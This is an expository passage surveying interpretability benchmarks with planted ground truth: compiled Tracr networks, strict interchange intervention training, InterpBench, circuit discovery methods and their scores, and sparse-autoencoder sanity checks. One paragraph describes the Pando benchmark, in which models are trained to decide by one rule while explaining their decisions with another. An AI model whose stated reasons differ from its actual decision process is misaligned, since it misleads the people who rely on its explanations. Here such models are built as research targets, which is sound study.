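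A compiled program can also serve as a teacher for a natural network. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a bigger version of GPT-2 small, to carry a compiled program's variables in its own activations. They minimised the sum of three losses:

L = L_CE + L_ALG + L_KL

- L_CE is the error on the task, such as adding two numbers.
- L_ALG compares the two models layer by layer. A learned linear map converts GPT-2's activations into the compiled model's smaller space, and the loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the result and the compiled model's activations, averaged over layers.
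- L_KL penalises changes in GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text.

They also made the model depend on the planted variables. After the last layer they had matched, they kept the part of the activations that encodes the variables and replaced the rest with activations from another example. The resulting models scored between 95% and 99.9% on the three tasks they tried. Adding noise to the planted part hurt performance much more than adding noise in random directions.

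Results were mixed on unfamiliar inputs. The model that checks whether brackets balance was right 98.5% of the time on sequences three times as long as those in training, compared with 88.6% for a model with ordinary fine-tuning. The model that counts the letter "x" was right only 2.8% of the time on longer sequences, slightly less often than its counterpart with ordinary fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and Soto accept that the model may not represent the same variables on inputs very different from its training data. Even on familiar inputs, their method specifies which variables should be present after each layer but not which heads or neurons compute them.

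Researchers can also get a readable program from a network without choosing the program themselves. In 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen restricted a transformer and its training so that they could convert the trained network into code. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues needed no such restrictions. They rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs, then used interventions to find a small part of each program that was enough for the task. They often recovered simple programs when the transformer worked on longer inputs than it was trained on. This suggests that RASP resembles what transformers learn, at least on algorithmic tasks. But a program recovered this way itself comes from an interpretability method, so using it to grade other methods would be partly circular. *Can Graph Learning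 Learn Circuits?* (2026) reviews several of these alternatives and concludes that circuits known by construction are still the clearest ground truth.

### Training a network to match a causal model

Interchange intervention training (IIT) trains a network to give the right outputs when researchers intervene inside it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start with a high-level causal model H and decide which part of the network N should carry each of its variables. For a variable V, the training loss is

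L_IIT = Σ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) ).

- b and s are a base input and a source input, and the sum runs over pairs of them.
- IntInv(H, b, s, V) is the output of H after an interchange intervention on V.
- Π(V) is the set of neurons or components that the researchers assigned to V, so the second IntInv is the output of the network under the matching intervention.
- Loss is an ordinary measure of error, such as squared error.

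Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. Its inputs p and q are 0 or 1, and it has two hidden values:

- h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q
- h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. In the high-level model, one variable holds p, the other holds q, and the output is true if both are 1. The researchers assigned p to h₁ and q to h₂.

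Suppose the base is (0,1), the source is (1,0), and the intervention is on the first variable. The high-level model takes p = 1 from the source, keeps q = 1 from the base, and answers "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5. The sum is only 0.95, so the network answers "false". The network gives the wrong answer on six of the 32 possible interventions, for an IIA of 81.25%. After one training step on an intervention like this, its weighted sum rises to about 1.08, its threshold falls to about 0.95, and it gives the right answer on all 32.

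If the loss is zero on every pair of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. The abstraction can also hold when the loss isn't zero. The retrained AND network gets every intervention right, but its loss is above zero because its numerical outputs don't match the targets exactly.

The guarantee covers only the variables in the high-level model. One of Geiger and colleagues' tasks uses a grid of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit indicates which of the other three to report. Their high-level model has a variable for each digit's value but treats recognising a digit as a single step. Training can therefore establish which part of the network carries each digit's value, but not how the network recognises the digits. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies IIT to patients with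 type 1 diabetes, notes that results can also depend on which parts of the network are assigned to the variables.

### Strict training

IIT never intervenes on components that have no assigned variable, so these can end up doing part of the work. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a high-level model that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the network adds up these three values:

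- A = 3x, the node in the circuit
- B = x + 2
- C = −x

The total is always 3x + 2. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping in A's source value gives 15 + 3 − 1 = 17, which is what the high-level model predicts. The network therefore passes every intervention on A. But swapping in B's source value gives 3 + 7 − 1 = 9, when the answer should still be 5 because B is supposed to have no role.

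Gupta and colleagues' strict version of the method (SIIT) adds a second loss to prevent this:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) ).

Here U is a component with no assigned variable, and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. The loss penalises the network whenever replacing U's activation with its value on another input makes the answer wrong. Vergara-Browne and Soto swap activations between examples for a similar purpose. A third loss trains the network to give correct answers without any intervention.

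Strict training still allows an unassigned component to contribute a constant. If B always equalled 2 and C always equalled 0, swapping in their values from other inputs would change nothing, and the strictness loss would be zero. But setting B to zero would make every answer wrong, so the choice of replacement value matters here too.

The original procedure intervened on one unassigned component at a time, which leaves another possible loophole. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suggest that two spare heads could both copy the work of the head in the circuit. A later MLP could then compare all three and ignore the odd one out, so changing any single spare head would have no effect. (The backup name movers in GPT-2 small show that natural networks can compensate for missing components in a similar way.)

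Changing all the unassigned components together would not fully solve the problem either. In the 3x + 2 example, replacing B and C with their values on the same source input leaves their sum at 2, so the output doesn't change. Anders and Garriga-Alonso instead include each unassigned component in an intervention with probability one half. The network then has to work under every combination of changes, whether to one component or several.

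Gupta and colleagues had updated the weights three times for each batch of data, once for each loss, because adding the losses together worked worse. Anders and Garriga-Alonso also simplified the training by combining the losses, which worked once they set the optimiser to give less weight to past steps.

### The InterpBench collection

InterpBench, the collection that Gupta and colleagues built with SIIT, contains 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the high-level model is a transformer compiled by Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the underlying programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The tasks include reversing a sequence, removing consecutive duplicates and detecting spam from keywords. The remaining transformer implements the simplified IOI circuit.

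Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the program-based models and the IOI model in their original evaluation. They trained the 16 until both IIA and its strict counterpart reached 100% on held-out data. The strict measure is the share of interventions on unassigned components that leave the output unchanged. They later added the other 69 program-based models, using the combined loss and the new way of choosing unassigned components. Not all of these reach 100%, but their scores are typically above 99.9%.

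Each new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, whereas the compiled networks usually have one or two, so a discovery method has extra heads to rule out. Gupta and colleagues assigned each head in the compiled network to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer.

The collection includes a model for the running fraction of "x" tokens, which shows how the ground truth differs between the compiled and SIIT versions. In the compiled version, researchers know which dimension holds is_x. In the SIIT version, they know which MLP has to compute is_x and which head has to compute the fraction, but not which neurons in the MLP take part or how its activations encode the result.

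Gupta and colleagues also left the inside of each head unconstrained. Some discovery methods treat the parts of a head that determine where it attends and what it copies as separate nodes. The answer key doesn't specify which of these parts belong to the circuit, so Gupta and colleagues counted the whole head as found if a method returned any part of it. The key for the IOI model is even coarser because they assigned each step of the circuit to an entire layer. It can't be used to check whether a method chose the right head within that layer.

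InterpBench's models each perform a single task, but Anders and Garriga-Alonso used SIIT to train several known circuits into one transformer, with more than one circuit running through the same MLP. They hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are common in natural networks, but did not get to test whether it did. The key for such a model specifies which circuits share an MLP, but not how they divide up its neurons.

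### Fine-tuning a rule into a language model

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) plants rules in a full language model by fine-tuning 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to answer yes-or-no questions according to randomly generated decision trees. Each question lists ten fields, and the tree uses between one and four of them. For example, a rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and an estimate of risk, and ignore the other seven fields.

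Zhong and colleagues trained each rule into the model's weights because an interpretability method could simply read a rule written in the prompt. They know which fields matter and where the thresholds lie, so their rules are more precise than the usual description of a model organism's quirk. But they do not claim that the models store the rules as decision trees. The rules are slightly approximate even as descriptions of behaviour, because they kept any model that followed its rule on more than 95% of held-out examples.

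They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Researchers can therefore see exactly what training added, but this doesn't reveal the circuit, because the addition may mostly redirect information that the original model already computed. For instance, a language model that can already compare numbers could reuse that ability to apply a threshold.

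### Planting structure in the training data

Researchers can also control only the data, without setting the weights or changing the training objective. The best-known example is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct inputs generated from known features, most of which are zero in any given input. When features are rare enough, the network can store more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

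In one case the network fits five features into two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a regular pentagon. If one feature is active, its two neighbours also receive a signal about 0.31 times as strong (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the other two receive a negative signal. The output neurons set negative values to zero, and a small negative offset can remove the neighbours' signals. This works well as long as two features are seldom active together. The researchers planted the five features but discovered the pentagon, which they could see directly because the network is so small.

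Real data have nested categories, such as animals, dogs and terriers, which a list of independent features doesn't capture. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, generate data with such categories. Their method borrows from percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies clusters of randomly occupied points on a grid. On a high-dimensional grid at the critical density, where an infinite cluster is about to appear, there are many small clusters and a few very large ones. The occupied points serve as data, so points in the same cluster tend to have similar inputs.

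One method builds categories by joining points in a random order. Each time two groups join, the new group gets a hidden variable with a random value. Each point also has a hidden variable of its own. For each point, the network has to predict the sum of the values for all the groups that contain it, divided by the square root of the number of those groups.

Suppose a cluster has four points. Points 1 and 2 join first, then points 3 and 4, and finally the two pairs. If the value is 0.6 for the whole cluster, −0.3 for the first pair and 1.4 for point 1, the target for point 1 is (0.6 − 0.3 + 1.4)/√3, or about 0.98. Point 2 shares the cluster and pair values, so if its own value is −0.8, its target is (0.6 − 0.3 − 0.8)/√3, or about −0.29.

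Simulating a grid with so many dimensions would be impractical, so Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson use a shortcut. For each cluster, they arrange the points in random order around a circle, with each point as its own group. They then repeatedly pick a random point and link it to a random member of the next group around the circle, which merges the two groups. This produces the links between points and the nested categories at the same time, and is fast enough for datasets with millions of points. Finally, they place linked points near each other in the input space.

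They trained small networks on one dataset with a single cluster and another with many. For each hidden variable, they then fitted a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts the variable from the network's activations. The probes predicted the variables better from the activations than from the raw inputs, so the networks had made the variables easier to read. But their accuracy was about the same at every layer, whereas one might expect some progression if the networks added up the categories step by step, from the broadest to the narrowest.

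The networks may not use the hidden variables at all. The networks' predictions explained 94% of the variation in the targets on the single-cluster data and 88% on the other dataset, while copying the target of the nearest known point explained 94% and 86%. A network could therefore do well by comparing inputs, without using the hidden variables. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson describe their probes as correlational and say that testing specific claims about the mechanism will require interventions.

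## Does the network really use the planted mechanism?

The answer key for a planted network can be wrong, because the network may not use the mechanism that researchers meant to plant. Scoring against a wrong key penalizes methods that find the real mechanism and rewards methods that return the intended one. How much evidence the key needs depends on how researchers planted the mechanism.

### Compiled networks

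A compiled network needs the least, because Tracr sets every weight and nothing outside the planted circuit could do the work instead.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested the compiled running-fraction network anyway, along with one that reverses a sequence. They asked three questions about each circuit:

- When the circuit runs alone, do it and the full network outscore each other about equally often?
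- When the circuit is missing, are the remaining network's scores unrelated to the original's?
- Does removing an edge from the circuit matter more than removing one from a random path added to it?

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests, and the IOI circuit that people found in GPT-2 small failed all three. Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test found no fault, which could also happen with too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that occurs.

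Even when the key is right, a smaller part of the network may reproduce the output. In the hand-built XOR network, for example, the OR neuron always outputs 1 if the test inputs never include (0,0), so replacing its output with the average changes nothing. The NAND neuron on its own then counts as a perfectly faithful circuit, although the network has two working neurons.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* compared a graph-based method trained on answer keys with a version of Subnetwork Probing, which searches for a small set of components that preserves the network's behaviour. On InterpBench's trained networks, the graph-based method matched the planted edges better, with an average precision of 0.49 against 0.35, but the circuits from Subnetwork Probing preserved behaviour better, scoring 0.86 against 0.82. Reproducing the output is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is the planted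 one, and researchers have to intervene inside the network to confirm an answer key.

### Networks trained to match a circuit

Strict training (SIIT) can fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied it to 30 more TracrBench programs, and 21 of the resulting networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs. Another program did not compile within the time limit, which left eight usable networks. The paper also excluded one of InterpBench's released models because it was defective.

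Errors in such keys could also affect other benchmarks. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a model trained in the InterpBench style to implement a known IOI circuit, and scores methods by how well they identify the circuit's edges.

After training their 16 main program-based models to 100% on both IIA and its strict counterpart, Gupta and colleagues measured how much each component matters. The node effect of a component V is the share of input pairs for which

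IntInv(N, b, s, V) ≠ y_b.

The measure is how often swapping in V's value from a source input makes the output differ from the correct answer for the base input. For numerical outputs, a difference of 0.05 or more counts.

A component can belong to the circuit and still have a modest node effect. In the hand-built XOR network, swapping the OR neuron's value changes the output in only 5 of the 16 combinations of base and source. For instance, if the base is (1,1), NAND is 0 and the output stays at 0 whatever the value of OR. The important check is whether components outside the circuit have effects close to zero.

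An intervention can also make the network less sure of an answer without changing it. For tasks with categories, Gupta and colleagues therefore used a second measure:

(D_after − D_before) / (D_source − D_before).

Each D is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the network's output and the correct answer for the base input. D_before uses the unmodified network, D_after uses the network with one component swapped, and D_source uses the network's output on the source input. A result of 0 means the swap did not increase the divergence, and 1 means it increased the divergence as much as running the whole network on the source input would.

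A second set of models was trained with the same set-up but no strictness loss, to see what strict training adds. These IIT models also reached 100% IIA, but components outside the intended circuit often had large effects on the output, by both measures. A model can therefore have a perfect IIA score even when the intended circuit is not a correct description of how it computes its output.

The SIIT models did much better. In 12 of the 16, no component outside the circuit had a node effect above 0.00, to two decimal places. The worst case was a component in the running-fraction model, at 0.09. (That model had scored 100% on the strict measure, so the two checks disagree slightly, perhaps because they used different samples or tolerances.)

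The gap between components inside and outside the circuit is also much clearer in the model with the planted IOI circuit than in GPT-2 small. In the planted model, components in the circuit have effects between 0.48 and 1, and those outside have effects of at most 0.001. In GPT-2 small, the average effect is 0.028 inside the human-found circuit and 0.009 outside it, and some components outside have larger effects than some inside. Swapping the first MLP in GPT-2 small changes the answer 99.9% of the time, but the researchers who found the circuit did not study that MLP, so the circuit usually used as ground truth omits it.

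In the model that copies its input unchanged, at least one component in the answer key has a node effect of 0.00, even though components in the key should matter. This doesn't contradict the 100% IIA, because the matching part of the compiled network may have no effect either. But a discovery method that leaves the component out would lose marks for a reasonable answer.

### Other ablations

Gupta and colleagues trained and tested these models with swapped values, so they repeated the test using averages and zeros instead. The first three columns of numbers below give the largest effect of any single component outside the circuit. The last two give the network's accuracy after replacing all components outside the circuit at once.

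| Task | Swap | Average | Zero | Accuracy, all averaged | Accuracy, all zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running fraction of "x" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 88.9% | 54.4% |
| Detect spam | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Reverse words, with exceptions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 83.7% | 54.8% |

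Averaging one component at a time gives nearly the same results as swapping, but zeroing gives different ones. In the bracket model, half of the components outside the circuit change at least 75% of the outputs when set to zero. In the spam detector, the expected pattern is reversed, since zeroing any one component in the circuit has no effect, while zeroing one outside it changes 10% of the outputs.

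Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean the circuits "are not entirely true", but they add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. That concern is reasonable, because a component may never take the value zero on real inputs, and setting it to zero may make later layers behave in ways they otherwise never would.

Zero ablation also detects the constant contributions that strict training permits. In a task with numerical outputs, even a constant of 0.05 counts as an effect. Most of the outside components with large zero-ablation effects have small activations that hardly vary, which fits this explanation. One exception is the final MLP in a model that counts words by length. Gupta and colleagues say its role is not well understood.

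Whether a constant belongs in the circuit is partly a matter of definition. It carries no information about the input, so a researcher who wants to know how the network tells inputs apart can leave it out. But a discovery method that uses zero ablation will find it, which counts as an error if the key omits it. The key therefore has to come with a list of the interventions it holds for.

Other replacements can mislead too, which also weakens the general objection to zero ablation. Shi and colleagues compared knocking out a circuit that humans had found in GPT-2 small with knocking out the entire model. When they used activations from an altered prompt as replacements, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit, both for IOI and for a task that compares years. This strange result disappeared when they used zeros.

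The complaint also doesn't explain why accuracy falls when averages replace all the outside components together. Replacing a component whose output never varied would do nothing, because its output would already equal its average. So at least some of these components must vary, and the network must be sensitive to that variation when several of them change together.

Small effects could add up. If eight components each shifted a numerical answer by 0.04, none would count as having an effect alone, but together they could shift it by 0.32. Components could also compensate for one another, since the original training procedure changed only one at a time.

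Gupta and colleagues reply that replacing many components at once pushes the network's activations outside their normal range, and that natural networks have the same problem. They also show that the running-fraction model's accuracy depends on the tolerance. With all the outside components averaged, 28.9% of its answers are within 0.1 of the original, 84.1% within 0.25 and 98.9% within 0.5. This is a weak defence, because the correct answer is always between 0 and 1, so a network that always answered 0.5 would never miss by more than 0.5.

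So changing one component at a time gives good evidence that the key lists the components that carry information about the answer. The evidence that these components can do the task without the others is much weaker, at least for some of the 16 models. The other 69 program-based models were trained with changes to random groups of components outside the key, which should help. Replacing all the outside components together would be a good test of whether it did.

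### Inputs and parts that the key does not cover

Strict training prevents components outside the planted mechanism from affecting the answer, but only on inputs like those in the training data. On a longer text or an unusual combination of tokens, one of these components could start to affect it. A validation set drawn from the same distribution can't reveal this. Vergara-Browne and Soto's letter-counting model shows how badly a model can perform outside its training distribution, since it almost always failed on longer sequences.

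The key also covers only whole heads and layers. An intervention on a head's output gives the same result however the head computed it, so a perfect IIA score doesn't show that the head works the same way as its counterpart in the compiled network.

### Fine-tuned rules

The evidence is weaker when researchers plant a rule by fine-tuning, because they usually check only the model's answers. A model can meet the 95% accuracy threshold that Zhong and colleagues used while following a different rule. Suppose the planted rule is to answer "yes" when a risk estimate exceeds 70, and the estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A model that uses 73 as its cutoff still agrees with the rule on 97% of inputs.

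The errors could also be concentrated in one place. A tree that tests four fields has 16 endpoints, each covering roughly 6% of inputs if the splits are even. A model could get three-quarters of the inputs at one endpoint wrong and still pass.

Even 100% accuracy would not show that the model computes the rule as a tree. Suppose the rule is to answer "yes" if oversight is low and logging is off. A model could check oversight first and then logging, as a tree does, or check them in the opposite order. It could also give one point for each condition that is met and answer "yes" if the total exceeds 1.5. All three procedures give the same answer on every input.

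Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models compute the rules as trees. Their main score measures whether an interpretability method helps predict the fine-tuned model's actual answers, so a model that departs from its rule doesn't make this score wrong. Their second score compares the fields that a method identifies with the fields in the planted rule, so it does depend on whether the model uses those fields.

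Zhong and colleagues trained 240 of the 720 models to decide by one rule and to explain their decisions with another that uses entirely different fields. A method that detects the second set of fields may have found ones the model really uses, but only to write its explanations. The label is therefore correct for the decision but incomplete for the model as a whole.

### The minimum evidence for a label

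No set of tests can rule out every other description of a network, and some networks may fit several high-level models equally well. But labeling a trained network as using the planted mechanism requires at least five kinds of evidence.

1. **Behaviour.** The network should give the intended answers on fresh inputs. Researchers should check this after reloading the saved weights, as the team behind *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* did, since other people will use the saved version.

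2. **Interventions on the aligned parts.** Changing each component that carries a variable should have the effect that the high-level model predicts. Researchers should report the results for each component separately, because an average can hide one that does nothing. For a fine-tuned rule, which names no components, they can at least change one input field at a time and see whether the answer changes when it should.

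3. **Interventions on everything else.** *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which proposes standards for reviewing claims about circuits, includes the requirement that changes outside a circuit should not reproduce the effect of changes inside it. Researchers should test the outside components in groups as well as singly, to catch backups and small effects that add up.

4. **More than one kind of ablation.** Swaps, averages and zeros can give different answers, and the disagreement is informative. If only zeroing a component matters, it may be supplying a constant. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* also calls for a small tolerance fixed in advance, which would prevent researchers from loosening it until a circuit passes.

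5. **Inputs outside the training distribution.** Researchers should try longer texts, rare tokens and new formats, repeat the interventions on them, and state where the label stops holding. Zhong and colleagues did part of this by training on about 1,000 sentence templates and testing on a format that the models had never seen. This checks whether the rule survives a change of wording, though not whether the model computes it in the same way.

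## How well do interpretability methods recover what was planted?

The better circuit discovery methods usually rank planted edges above other edges, but the best method changes from one benchmark to the next. Methods that look for planted features or rules do less well, and some miss them even under favourable conditions.

### How circuit discovery methods work

A circuit discovery method needs a behaviour to explain and usually pairs of inputs with different correct answers. For IOI, the two inputs might be identical except that John gives the drink in one and Mary gives it in the other. Researchers also choose a measure of the output, such as the logit difference. The method then looks for the edges that affect this measure.

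The most direct approach is edge activation patching. It runs the network on the first input, replaces the value on one edge with its value on the second input, and records how much the output measure changes. This takes a separate run for every edge and every pair of inputs, which is slow even for GPT-2 small. It can also miss edges that back each other up, because patching either one alone doesn't change the output.

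ACDC works backwards from the network's output, deleting each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Deleted edges stay deleted during later tests. If two edges are interchangeable, ACDC therefore deletes the first one it tests and keeps the other. The resulting circuit still works, but which edge it contains depends on the order of the tests.

Subnetwork probing (SP) gives each component a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its normal activation gets through, then adjusts all these numbers together by gradient descent. The training objective rewards preserving the network's output and penalises keeping many components. An edgewise version learns a number for each edge instead.

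Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing edges separately by estimating their effects from gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

effect ≈ (a_u − a_u′) × ∂m/∂a_v.

Here a_u and a_u′ are u's activations on the first and second inputs, and m is the output measure. The derivative is how fast m changes as v's input changes. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every edge, so EAP is fast even on large models.

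The estimate fails where the network's response is curved or flat. Suppose m equals the activation a but is capped at 1, and a is 3 on the first input and 0 on the second. Replacing 3 with 0 lowers m from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But because of the cap, the derivative of m at a = 3 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the derivative over several points between the two inputs. With five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), the derivative is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying this by the difference of 3 gives an estimate of 0.6. With ten points, the estimate would be 0.9.

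### Scoring a ranking of edges

A method that returns more edges tends to find more of the true ones, but it also includes more false ones. Researchers therefore often compare methods across all cut-offs using the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a method gives three true edges scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and three false edges scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. The true edge scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a true and a false edge (the exception is 0.2 and 0.6), so the ROC AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. An AUC below 0.5 means true edges tend to rank lower than false ones.

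ACDC and SP return a circuit rather than a ranking of edges, so Gupta and colleagues ran them at many settings, from lenient to strict, and recorded the share of the true edges and the share of the false edges that each circuit contained. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which plots one share against the other.

A method can get a high ROC AUC and still recover a poor circuit, because most edges in a network are usually false. In a network with 10 true edges and 1,000 false ones, a method might rank 50 false edges above all the true ones and the other 950 below them. Its ROC AUC would be 0.95, but its 50 top-ranked edges would all be false.

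### The InterpBench ranking

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods, including ACDC, on their 16 main program-based models. The table compares the other four with ACDC. The effect size is the probability that ACDC's ROC AUC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Compared with ACDC | Effect size | p-value |
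|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| SP on components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| SP on edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

ACDC clearly beat the component version of SP and plain EAP, which was the weakest of the five methods. An earlier comparison, which graded methods on a few tasks against circuits that people had found, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and SP.

The scoring accounts for part of SP's disadvantage. SP selects components, so Gupta and colleagues counted every edge between two selected components as selected. If the true circuit is A → B → C and the network also has an edge from A to C, selecting exactly the right components still produces a false edge, A → C. The edgewise version avoids this problem and came much closer to ACDC.

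The p-value for edgewise SP looks too low for such a tiny effect. Gupta and colleagues name an unpaired test, but with 16 models and an effect size of 0.54, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7. Their figures fit a paired test, which compares the two methods on each model. If they ran a paired test, ACDC was fairly consistently ahead of edgewise SP, but not by much.

Gupta and colleagues also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. That slightly overstates the result, because failing to find a difference on 16 models doesn't show that there is none. On a model that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and the researchers don't know why. They suspect that unusually small gradients in their trained models hurt the performance of plain EAP and SP, which would make part of the ranking an artefact.

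### MIB and later comparisons

*MIB* tested a wider range of methods in 2025, but on only one planted model, the small transformer with a known IOI circuit. It also tested them on four natural language models, where there was no answer key. For those it measured circuit faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m(C) is the output measure when only the circuit runs normally, m(N) is its value for the whole network, and m(∅) is its value with everything ablated. If these are 3, 4 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. *MIB* calculates faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and takes the area between the curve and a line at 1. This area, called the circuit-model distance, is 0 when the circuits match the whole network at every size.

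The table compares results on the planted model with results on GPT-2 small for the same IOI task.

| Method | Planted model, ROC AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, using averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, using swapped values | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
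| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

One version of EAP-IG, EAP-IG-inputs, gradually moves the network's input from one example to the other and lets the network compute everything else. The other version, EAP-IG-activations, does the same with the activations at each layer in turn, which takes longer. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over edges, much like edgewise SP. Information flow routes uses no interventions and connects two components when the output of one closely resembles the input of the other.

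Plain EAP does much better in *MIB* than it did on InterpBench. It roughly matches EAP-IG-inputs when it uses swapped values and beats it when it uses averages. *MIB* did not include ACDC, so we can't tell from its results whether ACDC would have kept its lead. Small differences in score mean little with only one planted model. Even the random scores, averaged over three attempts, came out at 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

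Surprisingly, exact edge activation patching, the method that EAP approximates, was the best method on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the planted model. *MIB* suggests that the method was run on too few examples because it is so slow, and that testing each edge alone poorly predicts the effect of changing several together. Neither explanation is fully satisfying, because noise from a small sample should pull the score towards 0.5, not down to 0.28, and EAP also scores each edge separately.

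EAP's results also show why known ground truth is useful. On GPT-2 small, EAP scores far better with swapped values than with averages. But *MIB* also used swapped values to measure faithfulness, which it acknowledges favours methods that search in the same way. On the planted model, where EAP is scored against the known edges, it does slightly better with averages.

*MIB* concludes that EAP-IG-inputs performs best overall, mainly because of its faithfulness on natural models. Later work has mostly tried to improve on those faithfulness scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams submitted eight circuit discovery methods. One team averaged scores from several existing methods. Another repeatedly resampled the data and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept switching between helping and hurting.

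Both approaches matched or beat the earlier methods on many of the tasks they were tried on, but which method did best depended on the measure. One measure, the average of f over circuit sizes, can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. The averaging team reached 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2 small, so its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the whole network did. Such circuits may be useful, but they don't closely match what the network does. None of the submissions has a score on the planted model, so the competition doesn't show whether the new methods find more of the true edges.

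Circuit discovery methods are becoming easier to compare. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library with 13 discovery algorithms. Its recommended default is EAP-IG, and it reports six diagnostics for each circuit because changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. Seth and colleagues have tested six of the algorithms on several families of language model, but have validated the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2.

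Another way to test a method is to see whether it can tell two known mechanisms apart. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. The first rule is to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. The second is to answer from a memorised list of pairs, without using the rest of the prompt.

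Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. When Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on these models, it returned circuits for the two rules that differed in both structure and function. Telling two mechanisms apart is easier than recovering every edge, but the test is a useful control because the team had found that ACDC often returns different-looking circuits for a single mechanism.

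### Sparse autoencoders and known features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features instead of circuits. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and is trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately as sums of only a few latents at a time. Researchers hope that the latents will match the features the model itself uses.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this hope on artificial activations with known features. The paper drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each data point. It gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, so the dictionary size and sparsity were right from the start. It measured recovery by comparing each true feature with the most similar latent.

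Three common types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained between 67% and 73% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in what the paper calls the constant setting, one of two ways of generating the data, so the task was possible at least in that setting. The other three had found different directions that reconstructed the activations reasonably well.

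Suppose two features point at right angles and always appear together with equal strength. One latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the data perfectly, and more sparsely than two latents would. But its cosine similarity with each true feature is only 0.71, and it can't represent either feature by itself.

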